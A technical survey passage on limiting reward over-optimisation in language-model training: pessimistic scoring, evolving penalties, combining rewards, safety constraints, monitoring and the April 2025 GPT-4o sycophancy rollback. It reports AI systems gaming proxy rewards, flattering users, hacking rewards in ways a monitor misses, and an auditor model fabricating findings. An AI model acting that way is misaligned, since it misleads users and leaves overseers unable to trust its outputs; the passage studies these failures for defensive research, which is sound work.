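Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, estimate uncertainty with one reward model and a small additional network. They train the small network to predict the reward model's internal features on ordinary answers from the policy. Its predictions are good for familiar kinds of answer and poor for unusual ones, so its error serves as a warning. The pessimistic score is

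proxy reward − λ × prediction error.

They tested this on best-of-n with answers from Llama 3.2 3B. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy with the reward model alone peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at n = 512. With the penalty, accuracy peaked at 82.6% and was still 81.1% at n = 512. The penalty worked less well when the small network predicted the features of a random network, the usual approach in research on exploration. In a separate comparison at n = 512, the best result with those features was 74.9%, against 81.0% with the reward model's features.

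Much of the benefit came from avoiding odd answers, and little from the reward model. Choosing the answer with the smallest prediction error and ignoring the reward gave 80.3% on GSM8K at n = 512. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks outside the small network's training data, this rule reached 22.1%, compared with 11.0% for the combined score and 1.7% for the reward model alone. When the reward model is that misleading, subtracting a penalty from its score isn't enough.

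These results all concern choosing among finished answers. During training, a policy can also learn to produce text that the small network scores as familiar, which would make the penalty a second proxy to exploit. The method also penalises unusually good answers. A designer should therefore test it in a pilot run before using it in training.

### Writing new penalties during training

The restraints described so far are fixed before training begins, when nobody knows which exploits the policy will discover. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, add penalties as exploits appear. They argue that no reward model or combination of reward models is likely to stay free of exploits throughout a long run.

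In their method, Dynalize, a strong language model reads 32 recent answers every five training steps. It also sees their rewards and whether each one scored above or below the average for its prompt. It looks for undesirable habits among the above-average answers, since training is about to reinforce those, and proposes at most one new penalty. A proposal needs evidence from at least two prompts. A smaller model then checks every new answer against the current list, and the reward becomes

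proxy reward − 0.5 × (number of penalties that apply).

A penalty leaves the list once the sampled answers no longer trigger it. Proposals run in the background, so training doesn't have to wait for them.

Baldo and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model for 200 steps on clinical counselling and on creative writing, and used outside benchmarks to measure quality:

| Training | Counselling, peak | Counselling, final | Writing, peak | Writing, final |
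|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.37 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| With evolving penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

Late in training, the run without penalties had the higher proxy reward on both tasks, but its answers had become repetitive. About 60% of its counselling replies began with "Okay", and almost all of its stories contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. More than 90% of the counselling replies showed at least one of the 20 habits that Dynalize had identified.

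The penalties slowed over-optimisation but did not end it, since both benchmark scores still fell slightly from their peaks. They are also reactive, so under Dynalize, replies beginning with "Okay" spread just as quickly until a penalty targeted them. A subtle error, such as confident but wrong clinical advice, could be much harder to spot in a sample of 32 answers. For safety training, where a few harmful answers may be too many, evolving penalties are better as a supplement to fixed rules than as a replacement.

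### Comparing the restraints

The main ways to limit over-optimisation in a one-stage run on fixed preference pairs are a divergence penalty, an imitation term and adjusted labels. Such a run has no separate reward to bound or average, and it samples no answers for a judge to read. Restraints that depend on a separate reward or sampled answers become available if the run includes reinforcement learning.

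| Restraint | Failure it addresses | Cost | Use in one-stage training |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | Large overall drift; fails if errors are heavy-tailed | A reference model and a β to tune for each task | Possible, but drift from a pretrained model includes learning to answer |
| Bounded reward | A few answers with huge scores | Almost no computation; hides differences among the best answers | Only with a separate reward |
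| Chi-squared penalty | Large increases in rare answers | About the same as DPO; slows learning from other models' answers | Poor choice if the reference is the pretrained model |
| Imitation term | Probability moving to answers outside the data | Little if it reuses the chosen answers; too much weight lowers quality | Already present; reduce its weight once the model can answer |
| Dynamic labels | Unlucky labels on rarely compared answers | An extra setting and a changing label for each pair | Could be added to the preference term |
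| Reward-model ensemble | Errors that differ between reward models | Several models to train and run | Only with a separate reward; misses shared errors |
| Pessimistic scoring | High scores for unusual answers | A small extra network and more computation per answer | Only with a separate reward; tested on best-of-n, not on training |
| Evolving penalties | Bad habits that spread during training | A judge for every answer and regular calls to a stronger model | Only if the run samples its own answers |

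## Combining several rewards in one objective

Each restraint adds a term to an objective that often has several already, because developers want answers that are helpful, harmless, well formatted and not too long. The usual way to combine such goals is a weighted sum:

total reward = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_k r_k,

where each r is the reward for one goal and each w is a fixed weight. Dhillon, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *L3Ms*, describe how developers usually pick the weights. They train a model, check it against minimum requirements, such as a limit of 100 words, then change the weights and try again.

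### What a weighted sum trades away

A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other available policy does better on one goal without doing worse on another. When all the weights are positive, the policy with the highest weighted sum of rewards is Pareto-optimal. But many policies are Pareto-optimal, and a designer can't tell from the weights in advance which one training will reach.

When an objective adds several rewards together, training often favours the one that is easiest to raise, even at the expense of the others. Suppose a model solves 50% of mathematics problems and keeps 20% of its answers under a length limit. By shortening its reasoning, it could keep 95% of answers under the limit and still solve 40% of the problems. If both rewards have a weight of 1, the total rises from 0.70 to 1.35. If the weight on length is reduced to 0.25, the total still rises, from 0.55 to 0.64. Shortening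 the reasoning lowers the total only when the weight on length is below about 0.13.

Even with fixed weights, the balance between length and correctness also changes throughout training. The slope of a reward that is either 0 or 1 is roughly proportional to p(1 − p), where p is here the share of answers within the length limit. The push towards short answers therefore grows as p rises from 20% to 50%, then falls by four fifths by the time p reaches 95%.

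Using average scores creates another problem, which no choice of weights can solve. Suppose a model can respond to a risky question in three ways. Full instructions score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness, a refusal scores 0 and 1, and a careful partial answer scores 0.3 and 0.6. A policy that gives full instructions 35% of the time and otherwise refuses averages 0.35 and 0.65, so it beats the careful answer on both goals. Most people would still prefer a model that always gives the careful answer.

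Rewards can also conflict within a single training step. Let g₁ and g₂ be the gradients of two rewards with weights w₁ and w₂. A small step along w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ changes the first reward in proportion to w₁|g₁|² + w₂ g₁ · g₂, and the second in proportion to w₂|g₂|² + w₁ g₁ · g₂. If the gradients have lengths 3 and 1 and the cosine of the angle between them is −0.5, their inner product is −1.5. With equal weights, the first reward rises by 7.5 units and the second falls by 0.5, even though both are part of the objective. The second reward improves only if its weight is more than 1.5 times the first one's.

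The scale of each reward matters as much as its weight. Suppose the helpfulness and safety scores for one prompt are independent, with standard deviations of 4 and 0.5. Their unweighted sum then has a correlation of 0.99 with helpfulness and 0.12 with safety. *Decomposer* (2026), which trains a model to turn symbolic music into programs, gives the same warning about rewards with high variance. A designer should therefore measure how much each reward varies within prompts before choosing weights.

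A weighted sum of rewards doesn't suit some goals, such as keeping answers between 100 and 125 tokens. A developer might combine one reward for length with another for its negative, but Dhillon and colleagues point out that the two cancel if they are weighted equally. If the weights differ, the sum is proportional to length or to its negative, so training pushes towards endless or empty answers until a KL penalty or early stopping halts the change in length.

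### Holding each reward near its useful range

Each reward in a sum can be over-optimised, and not all at the same time. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, studied this by training GPT-2 with two rewards to write the next line of an everyday conversation. One reward, METEOR, measured how closely the wording matched the real next line. The other used a classifier to check whether the line had the same intent as the real one, such as asking a question. As a stand-in for the true reward, they averaged six other automatic measures, three of overlap with the real line and three of variety.

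When a model was trained on each reward alone, with no KL penalty, the evaluation score rose and then fell. The reward's value at the peak is its proxy point, beyond which it stops tracking quality. A surface was then fitted to the evaluation scores as a function of both rewards. The two rewards are correlated, and the surface's highest point was not at the combination of their separate proxy points. No run had reached that highest point, so it was a prediction.

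To hold the rewards near these points, they replaced the fixed weights with learned ones, called Lagrange multipliers. Their best method, ξ-PPO, keeps the policy as close as possible to the initial model while requiring METEOR to equal 0.23 and the intent score to equal 0.48. When the intent score is below 0.48, its multiplier rises and training pushes the score up. When the score is above 0.48, the multiplier falls and can become negative, so training pushes the score down. A variant, μ-PPO, only requires each reward to reach its target, and its intent score drifted past the target.

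Both methods ended with higher evaluation scores than PPO with fixed weights. To make the comparison fair, Moskovitz and colleagues chose PPO's weights from 10 runs, the same number they had used to find the proxy points. When they trained three times as long, ξ-PPO was also more stable than PPO. Moving the targets 10% up or down made the results worse, and targets that accounted for the correlation between rewards worked better than targets set separately. Another variant, which maximised the weighted sum with a cap on each reward, did worse, apparently because its multipliers and rewards oscillated.

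Moskovitz and colleagues used the same six measures to set the targets and to judge the results. They chose these measures because they showed over-optimisation, not because they reflected human preferences. The experiment therefore shows that constraints can hold two rewards at their targets, and that this helps when the targets are right. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reused the approach with a single learned reward model and took the most conservative proxy point from several runs.

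Finding the targets takes the most computation. Moskovitz and colleagues also tried adjusting the targets during a single run of twice the normal length, which saved a lot of computation. This search still needs the judge's score for each pair of targets it tries. They note that the range of achievable targets was small in their task, so a random starting guess had a fair chance of being good.

### What group normalisation erases

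GRPO can lose information when there are several rewards. Developers usually add the rewards together before subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with two answers, each scored on two rewards that are either 0 or 1.

If one answer receives no reward and the other receives one, the totals are 0 and 1. Their mean is 0.5 and their standard deviation is 0.71, so the normalised values are −0.71 and +0.71. If the better answer receives both rewards, the totals are 0 and 2, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.41, and the normalised values are the same. Training therefore reinforces the better answer equally whether it meets one goal or both.

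GDPO normalises each reward separately within the group and then adds the results. It finally rescales them across the whole batch, so that adding more rewards doesn't make the steps larger. Before that last step, the table compares it with GRPO and with a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation:

| Totals for the two answers | GRPO | GRPO without division | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
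| 0 and 1 | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.5, +0.5 | −0.71, +0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71, +0.71 | −1, +1 | −1.41, +1.41 |

Normalising each reward separately can't recover every lost distinction. Liu and colleagues give the example of three answers that score 1, 1 and 0 on one reward and 0, 0 and 1 on the other. All three totals are 1, so GRPO gets no training signal from them. Contrary to their claim, GDPO gets none either when the rewards have equal weights. The second reward is 1 minus the first, so the two normalised rewards are opposites and cancel.

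Normalising each reward separately can also amplify noise. Suppose two answers score 2.0 and 1.0 for helpfulness, and 0.500 and 0.501 for safety. The sum of the raw scores clearly favours the first answer. After separate normalisation, the tiny safety difference counts as much as the large helpfulness difference, so the two cancel. With learned reward models, a designer should ignore a reward on any prompt where its scores differ by less than its noise.

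GDPO's measured gains are moderate. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and one for format. Averaged over five runs, GDPO reached 32.8% accuracy on a tool-calling benchmark and formatted 80.7% of answers correctly, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% for GRPO. GRPO without division reached 29.3% accuracy but never learned the format. For a 3B model, GDPO's advantage over GRPO was 1.7 percentage points in accuracy and 0.6 in format.

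Other developers have quickly adopted GDPO. *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026), for example, uses it to train a search agent.

### Making an easy reward depend on a hard one

Normalising rewards doesn't stop a model from favouring the easier one. When Liu and colleagues trained models on mathematics with rewards for correctness and for staying under 4,000 tokens, both GRPO and GDPO reached almost the full length reward within about 100 steps, while correctness fell. Correctness recovered better with GDPO. On the AIME competition problems, a 1.5B model scored 29.8% before training, 29.4% after GDPO and 23.1% after GRPO.

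Lowering the weight on length barely helped. For a 7B model, reducing it from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong AIME answers by no more than 1.3 points. That share clearly rose only at 0.25. This matches the arithmetic above, where the weight had to be very small before the trade stopped increasing the combined reward.

A better fix was to give the length reward only to correct answers. Under the plain sum, a short wrong answer and a long correct one both score 1. With the conditioned reward, wrong answers score 0, long correct ones 1 and short correct ones 2. The results for the 7B model on AIME were:

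| Training | Correct answers | Answers over the length limit |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, plain length reward | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO, plain length reward | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, conditioned length reward | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, conditioned length reward | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Only the last combination beat the untrained model on AIME, and it still removed most of the overlong answers. This is good evidence that the way a designer combines rewards can reduce exploitation.

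Conditioning reduces the problem, though Liu and colleagues say it removes it completely. If length and correctness are independent in the earlier example, the conditioned total at equal weights still rises from 0.60 to 0.78 when the model gives up accuracy for brevity. But at a weight of 0.25, the total now falls from 0.525 to 0.495. Giving up accuracy for brevity now lowers the total at any weight below 0.36, instead of 0.13, so the weights work over a much wider range. In the experiments, too, the share of overlong answers changed steadily with the weight only after conditioning.

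Adding a third reward can improve some results and worsen others. For programming problems, Liu and colleagues added a reward for code that runs without errors. Under GDPO, the share of faulty programs on CodeContests fell from 13.2% to 2.5%, but the share of tests passed also fell, by 0.2 to 3.3 points across four benchmarks. With all three rewards, GDPO and GRPO passed about the same number of tests, but GDPO's programs had fewer errors and its answers were more often within the limit.

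**Rubric rewards** raise the same questions with many more components. A rubric is a list of criteria for a good answer, such as "mentions the maximum dose", and usually a language model checks each one. The reward is often the share of criteria met. Suppose a medical rubric has ten equally weighted criteria. A fluent answer that gets the dose dangerously wrong but meets the other nine criteria would get 0.9, more than the 0.8 for a correct but curt answer that meets eight. Raising the dose criterion's weight helps a little. Setting the whole reward to zero when an answer fails that criterion is safer, and is a form of conditioning.

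Adding criteria doesn't necessarily make a reward harder to exploit. Wang and colleagues argue that combining many human goals into one score gives very different answers the same reward, and that training then favours the high-scoring answer that is easiest to produce. They list rubric grading among the settings where a policy can learn to exploit the judge. If one model grades every criterion, a confident tone that wrongly raises its score on one may do the same on the others. The conditioned rewards in the GDPO experiments relied on exact checks of length and correctness, so they are weaker evidence about rubrics that a model grades.

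### Learning the weight on safety during training

For safety, a designer usually knows the acceptable level of harm better than the right weight. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, therefore treat safety as a constraint. They asked labellers to compare answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and to mark each answer as safe or unsafe. From these labels they trained a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm, whose score is positive for harmful answers and negative for safe ones. Training then solves

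maximise average reward, subject to average cost ≤ −d,

where d sets how strict the constraint is. A multiplier λ turns this into the combined reward r − λ × cost. Training alternates between updating the policy and updating λ, which rises while the average cost is too high and falls once the constraint holds.

Dai and colleagues compared the learned multiplier with seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more sacrificed either helpfulness or safety. Weights of 1 and 2 did better but still fell short of the learned multiplier in GPT-4's comparisons of the answers. Labellers also agreed with each other more often when they judged helpfulness and safety separately (69.0% and 66.5% of the time) than when they gave one overall preference (61.7%).

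Over three rounds of training a 7B model, the share of harmful answers on the team's test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and people also rated the model as much more helpful. The multiplier doesn't account for all of this improvement, because each round also brought new preference data, and from the second round onwards researchers attacked the model and added the successful attacks to its training prompts.

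Safe RLHF is supported more by experiments than by proof. Moskovitz and colleagues explain that for alternating updates like those it uses, the standard theory guarantees only that the average over all steps converges to the solution, so the final policy can keep oscillating around it. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) presents an update method that guarantees convergence for the final policy.

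A more serious weakness is that the constraint limits only the average cost. Dai and colleagues wanted every answer to be safe, but reinforcement learning can't easily enforce that, so they limited the average instead. If 90% of answers have a cost of −2 and 10% have a cost of +18, the average is zero, so a constraint with d = 0 is satisfied even though one answer in ten is seriously harmful. Dhillon and colleagues describe a simple way to limit the share of harmful answers directly. The designer scores each answer 1 if it is harmful and 0 if it isn't, and limits the average score to, say, 1%. When harmful answers are rare, though, this score varies little between answers to the same prompt for most prompts, so the model learns from it slowly.

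Later work strengthens the constraint in other ways. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes HC-RLHF, which replaces the average with a guarantee that holds with high probability, and SafeDPO, which solves the constrained problem without reinforcement learning.

### Finding the weight before training

In *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) avoid alternating updates by computing λ in advance. Let g be an answer's safety score, where higher is safer. For any fixed λ, replacing r with r + λg in the earlier formula for π_opt gives the best policy.

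Suppose a prompt has two answers that the reference model gives equally often. One is helpful but risky (r = 1, g = 0), and the other is safe but unhelpful (r = 0, g = 1). At β = 0.5 and with no weight on safety, the best policy favours the risky answer by e², or about 7.4 to 1. If the designer requires the safe answer 90% of the time, its odds must be 9 to 1. With weight λ on safety, those odds are exp((λ − 1)/0.5), so the designer can calculate without any training that the right weight is λ = 1 + 0.5 log 9, or about 2.1.

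With many prompts and answers, the same idea becomes a search for the λ ≥ 0 that minimises

D(λ) = β × average over prompts of log E_ref[ exp((r + λh)/β) ],

where E_ref averages over the reference model's answers and h is an answer's safety score minus the average that the designer requires. The slope of D at any λ equals the average of h under the best policy for that λ. At the minimum the slope is zero and the policy meets the requirement exactly, unless the policy is already safe enough at λ = 0.

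Huang and colleagues prove that D is convex, so ordinary gradient descent can't get stuck in a false minimum. They also prove that λ is unique as long as no safety requirement duplicates another. Finally, they show that if the reward and safety scores are slightly wrong, the final policy falls short on reward and safety by amounts at most proportional to those errors. But they measure the errors on the reference model's answers, not on the answers that become common after training.

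In the experiments, they sampled 128 answers to each of 1,000 prompts from the 7B model that Dai and colleagues had started with. They computed λ for eight safety targets, relabelled preference pairs using r + λg and trained with DPO once for each target. The predicted safety gains matched the measured ones well. GPT-4 also judged the resulting models safer, at a given level of helpfulness, than the other models compared, including the first-round Safe RLHF model. But they used the same safety model to set λ and measure the gains, so the close match is only weak evidence that the safety model was right. They also tested only one constraint at a time.

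The number of answers per prompt mattered more than the number of prompts. About 600 prompts were enough for a stable λ, but with fewer than about 100 answers each, λ came out too large, especially for strict targets. The likely reason is that reweighting 128 sampled answers can't represent a policy more than log 128, or about 4.9 nats, from the reference model, and a strict target may be farther away than that.

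Designers without reward models can use a variant that first trains one model on helpfulness pairs and another on safety pairs, then uses the two models' implicit rewards. This variant did slightly worse because the implicit rewards were less accurate.

### Aligning for one goal after another

*Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (2024) reaches the same policy in two steps, with a method called SACPO. The best policy for the combined reward is proportional to

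π_ref · exp(r/β) · exp(λg/β).

The first two factors give the best policy for helpfulness alone. The last factor is what safety training adds when it uses that policy as both its starting point and its reference model, with a penalty strength of β/λ. In the two-answer example, the first step makes the risky answer 7.4 times as likely as the safe one. The second step, at a penalty strength of 0.5/2.1, or about 0.24, multiplies the odds of the safe answer by 66, which gives the same 9 to 1 odds in its favour as before.

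The order of multiplication doesn't matter, so the theorem also allows training for safety first and helpfulness second. A designer can therefore keep a separate dataset, loss and learning rate for each goal. But the theorem assumes each step reaches its exact optimum. Real training stops earlier, and Fernando and colleagues' experiments on forgetting suggest that the last goal will then have more influence than it should.

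The stepwise method also needs the right λ. Huang and colleagues criticise SACPO for setting λ conservatively, which may not solve the original problem, and Safe RLHF for adjusting it with inaccurate gradients. A designer can combine the methods by computing λ from sampled answers and then training for both goals, either at once or one after the other. In theory the final policy is the same, so the choice depends on which run is easier to tune.

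### Constraints in a one-stage run

One-shot alignment and SACPO both start from a finished SFT model, so neither is one-stage training. L3M, a method from Dhillon and colleagues, merges the stages by minimising the SFT loss under the constraint that each average reward reaches a minimum.

They enforce the constraints with a logarithmic barrier, a penalty that rises steeply near the limit. With a single constraint, the weight on its gradient is

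μ / max(margin, μ²),

where the margin is how far the average reward exceeds its minimum, and μ shrinks during training. At μ = 0.1, the weight is 0.1 when the margin is 1, rises to 1 when the margin is 0.1 and reaches 10 when the reward is at or below the minimum. At μ = 0.01, the first and last of these become 0.01 and 100. Early in training all the rewards have a gentle influence. Later, a reward that has met its requirement hardly affects the model, so there is little pressure to over-optimise it.

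Each training step uses either the SFT loss or the constraints, chosen at random. Training needs no reference model, but it does require sampling answers and scoring them. Dhillon and colleagues trained the pretrained Llama 7B this way on UltraChat conversations. With length limits of 50 to 75, 75 to 100, 100 to 125 and 125 to 150 tokens, answers averaged 64, 88, 112 and 127 tokens. The SFT loss stayed between 0.807 and 0.810 per token, compared with 0.805 for SFT alone. Individual answers could still fall outside the limits, because the constraints apply to averages.

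They also set minimum scores for helpfulness and harmlessness, and compared the barrier with learned multipliers like those in Safe RLHF. Both methods met the minimums. In the three settings where they tried both, the SFT loss was 0.814 to 0.820 with the barrier and 0.822 to 0.825 with learned multipliers, which overshot the required scores. This difference in loss is small, and ease of tuning may matter more, since they found learned multipliers extremely sensitive to the learning rate.

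The same reward models set these constraints and measured whether the model met them, and the comparison didn't include SFT followed by preference training. L3M is therefore a workable way to set goals in a one-stage run, but it hasn't yet been shown to produce better answers. The minimum for each reward should be below the point where the reward stops tracking quality. A designer has to find that point with an independent judge, as Moskovitz and colleagues did.

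A one-stage run on fixed preference pairs samples no answers, so its designer can't check an average reward during training. The designer can instead compute λ using answers from a short SFT run and relabel the pairs with r + λg, as Huang and colleagues did. The imitation term and early stopping both change the best policy, so the predicted level of safety won't be exact. The computed λ is a sensible first value, which the designer can raise or lower after measuring how often the trained model gives harmful answers.

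## Monitoring the run, refreshing the reward and deciding when to stop

Before training, a designer sets weights, targets and penalties based on measurements of an earlier model's answers. The answers change during training, so those measurements slowly go out of date. The designer needs signals that show when the proxy reward has stopped tracking quality, and a plan for what to do next.

### Signals, from the cheapest to the most expensive

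Measuring KL divergence takes almost no extra compute in a run that already has a reference model. It shows how far the policy has moved from that model, but not whether the move helped. In one comparison by Huang and colleagues, the policy that moved further also gave better answers. KL divergence is therefore most useful as the horizontal axis for plotting every other signal, and as an alarm. If it grows much faster than in the pilot run, the learning rate is probably too high or the penalty too weak.

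Drift figures from different projects are often not comparable, because some teams average the log-ratio over tokens, as Huang and colleagues do, and others sum it over the whole answer. A drift of 0.5 nats per token is 200 nats over a 400-token answer.

Answer length and diversity are nearly as easy to track, since this takes only a few hundred sampled answers. When Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with REINFORCE++, a policy-gradient method, its raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 15.8% to 26.4%, but its answers became 47% longer. After correction for length, the gain was 5.9 points instead of 10.6. On MT-Bench, another chat benchmark, the score fell from 6.4 to 6.3.

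A designer can track diversity by logging the entropy of the policy's next-token distribution, or how often two answers to a prompt open with the same words. Some loss of diversity is normal, because a model that has learned the right answer to a factual question should vary its answers less. A loss on open-ended prompts, such as requests for stories, is more worrying. It is also hard to reverse with reinforcement learning, which depends on differences in reward between answers.

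A held-out reward model, which training never uses, takes more compute because it has to score the samples. To get one, the designer can split the preference pairs in two and fit a reward model to each half, preferably starting from different pretrained models. The classic warning sign is a proxy reward that keeps rising while the held-out score levels off or falls.

In the three-answer example, the true reward improves at a rate equal to its covariance with the proxy reward, so a falling covariance gives an earlier warning. A designer could sample eight answers to each of 200 prompts, score them with both models and average the covariance within prompts. As this average approaches zero, further training on the proxy should raise the held-out score very little, even if that score hasn't yet fallen. Real networks follow the rule only roughly, so the trend matters more than the exact value.

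Average scores can also hide problems among the highest-scoring answers, which influence training the most. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, therefore compared the whole distributions of proxy and gold scores. Every 300 training steps, they rescaled both sets of scores on 2,000 unseen prompts and computed the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance that is zero only when the two distributions match. The discrepancy fell at first but rose again at high KL divergence, most rapidly with the first reward model they trained. Reading the answers in the top tenth by proxy reward is a simpler check for the same problem.

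Blind human comparison is the most expensive signal. Raters see two answers in random order and don't know which model wrote which. With 400 independent comparisons, the standard error of a win rate near 50% is 2.5 points, so a result of 55% is only two standard errors from a tie. Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many comparisons. Few projects can afford this for every checkpoint, so it makes sense to use human raters only for a shortlist. The raters also need enough time and knowledge to check what they read, or they will make the same mistakes as the original labellers.

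### How a judge becomes a proxy

Most teams choose between checkpoints with an automatic judge, usually a large language model. Keeping the best of K checkpoints is a form of best-of-n selection with n = K, so it selects for the judge's errors as well as for quality, even though no gradient passes through the judge.

Part of the error is noise. Suppose 20 checkpoints are equally good, and the judge compares each with a baseline on 500 prompts. Each win rate has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the checkpoint with the highest win rate will look about 4 points better than it is. With 5 reward models, 8 hyperparameter settings and 20 checkpoints from each run, there are 800 candidates, and the winner will look about 7 points better than it is. Using the same prompts for every checkpoint reduces this overestimate because the checkpoints then share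 some of the error, and scoring the winner again on new prompts removes it.

New prompts don't reveal the judge's systematic preferences. If the judge overrates a confident tone, it will favour overconfident checkpoints on any set of prompts. Only a judge with different preferences can reveal this bias.

The problem is worse when the judge's verdict is part of the reward. In *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) explain that penalising the hacks a monitor detects can reinforce the hacks it misses, so a monitor that is useful early in training may later fail to detect hacks. A falling detection rate could therefore mean that the model has stopped hacking the reward or that it now does so in ways the monitor can't detect.

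Their alternative, GRAFT, confines the learning from detected hacks to a designated set of parameters, which the developer removes after training. In their experiments, GRAFT prevented even hacks that the monitors couldn't detect, while the model still learned the intended task. They tested it only on small models with simple monitors.

It also matters whether the judge scores outputs individually or compares them. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviour. When the reward scored each investigation on its own, the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or state conclusions it hadn't established. Rewards based on comparing two investigations of the same target were more robust, though the team also had to add harmless targets to prevent false alarms. This suggests using side-by-side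 comparisons to choose checkpoints as well, although the experiment didn't test this.

A sensible arrangement is to train on one reward, choose checkpoints with a different judge, and base the release decision on a third evaluation, ideally by people. The third evaluation works only if the team uses it rarely, because each time its result leads to a change in the training recipe, the team is partly selecting for that evaluation, and its next result is less trustworthy.

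### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o is the best-documented case of a developer releasing a worse model because its measurements were favourable. OpenAI rolled the update out on 24 and 25 April in ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

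By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model, to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took around 24 hours.

OpenAI trains these updates with SFT followed by reinforcement learning on several reward signals, whose relative weights shape the result. This update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

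According to OpenAI, the changes together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. This can happen even if nobody lowers the primary signal's weight. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on user ratings, and a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. With a weight of 1 on the primary signal, the honest answer wins as long as the weight on user ratings is below 0.5. Above that, the flattering answer wins. (These numbers are invented, as OpenAI has not published its weights.)

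OpenAI's tests before release mostly supported the launch. Its offline evaluations, which run the model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. In A/B tests, which give the new model to a small share of users and compare the results, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had not asked them to check for sycophancy, and no evaluation required for release measured it. OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against the positive results and decided to launch, which it later called the wrong decision.

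The A/B tests were a poor check on this change because their measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data as the new reward. A model trained to earn users' approval will tend to do well on a test of that approval, whether or not its answers have improved. OpenAI concluded that the tests lacked the right signals to show sycophancy in enough detail.

OpenAI established the sequence of events, including the addition of the new reward, the favourable test results and the missing evaluation. It is more tentative about the cause. In what it calls an early assessment, it says that each change "may have played a part" and that user feedback probably amplified the shift. It had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. OpenAI does not report a run without the ratings signal in either of its accounts, so the size of that signal's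 contribution is unknown.

OpenAI's shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published earlier the same week, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. That fits the later explanation, since a thumbs-up records how an answer felt at the time, not whether the advice turned out well. The case shows a new proxy pulling a model in the wrong direction, but neither account plots quality against training time, so we can't tell whether stopping the same run earlier would have helped.

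OpenAI then added sycophancy evaluations to its release process and committed to treating problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a launch. It said it would block a launch based on proxy measurements or testers' judgement even when A/B results look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, add an optional early-access phase for some releases, and improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests. It said it would weight long-term user satisfaction heavily when using feedback in training.

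### Refreshing the reward with new comparisons

A designer can use monitoring to decide when to stop, but improving the model further requires a better reward, because the original preference pairs consist of answers that the policy no longer gives. Iterated RLHF addresses this by sampling new pairs from the latest policy, having people label them, retraining the reward model and optimising the policy again.

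Wolf and colleagues made the first systematic study of over-optimisation in this process. They used a 410-million-parameter Pythia model as the policy and reward models of 70 and 160 million parameters. A 7-billion-parameter reward model replaced human labellers. In each of four rounds, they added new comparisons on 1,000 prompts and then ran 6,000 steps of PPO with a very weak KL penalty, which let the policies drift far enough to over-optimise. They ran most methods with eight random seeds.

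They tested three decisions that a team has to make in every round:

| Decision | Options tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Which comparisons to train the reward model on | The newest only; a sample from all rounds; everything so far | Everything so far worked best |
| Which reward to optimise | The newest reward model; the average or minimum of all scores; one model with averaged parameters | Little difference with 70M models; the average and minimum improved greatly with 160M models |
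| Where to start the policy | The original SFT model; the last policy; a blend of a round's starting and final parameters | The SFT model was the most robust |

After one round, the gold score fell below zero once KL divergence passed about 200 nats. After four rounds that restarted from the SFT model, the score stayed positive even at high KL divergence, regardless of which comparisons the team had kept.

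The reward model trained on only the newest comparisons used the same number of prompts as the first-round model but resisted over-optimisation much better, so fresh comparisons help even without a larger dataset. Keeping the old comparisons as well helped further, particularly between 50 and 200 nats. Training on both requires more computation, because over four rounds the reward models train on ten rounds' worth of data instead of four.

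When each round started from the previous round's policy, the policy over-optimised again in the second round and never recovered. Its average gold score did not exceed zero in the third or fourth round. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to falling entropy, since a policy with a narrow range of outputs rarely samples anything better. Runs that restarted from the SFT model, with the preference data sampled in the same way, improved every round. Blending parameters gave steady improvement on average, but the runs that had over-optimised most did not recover.

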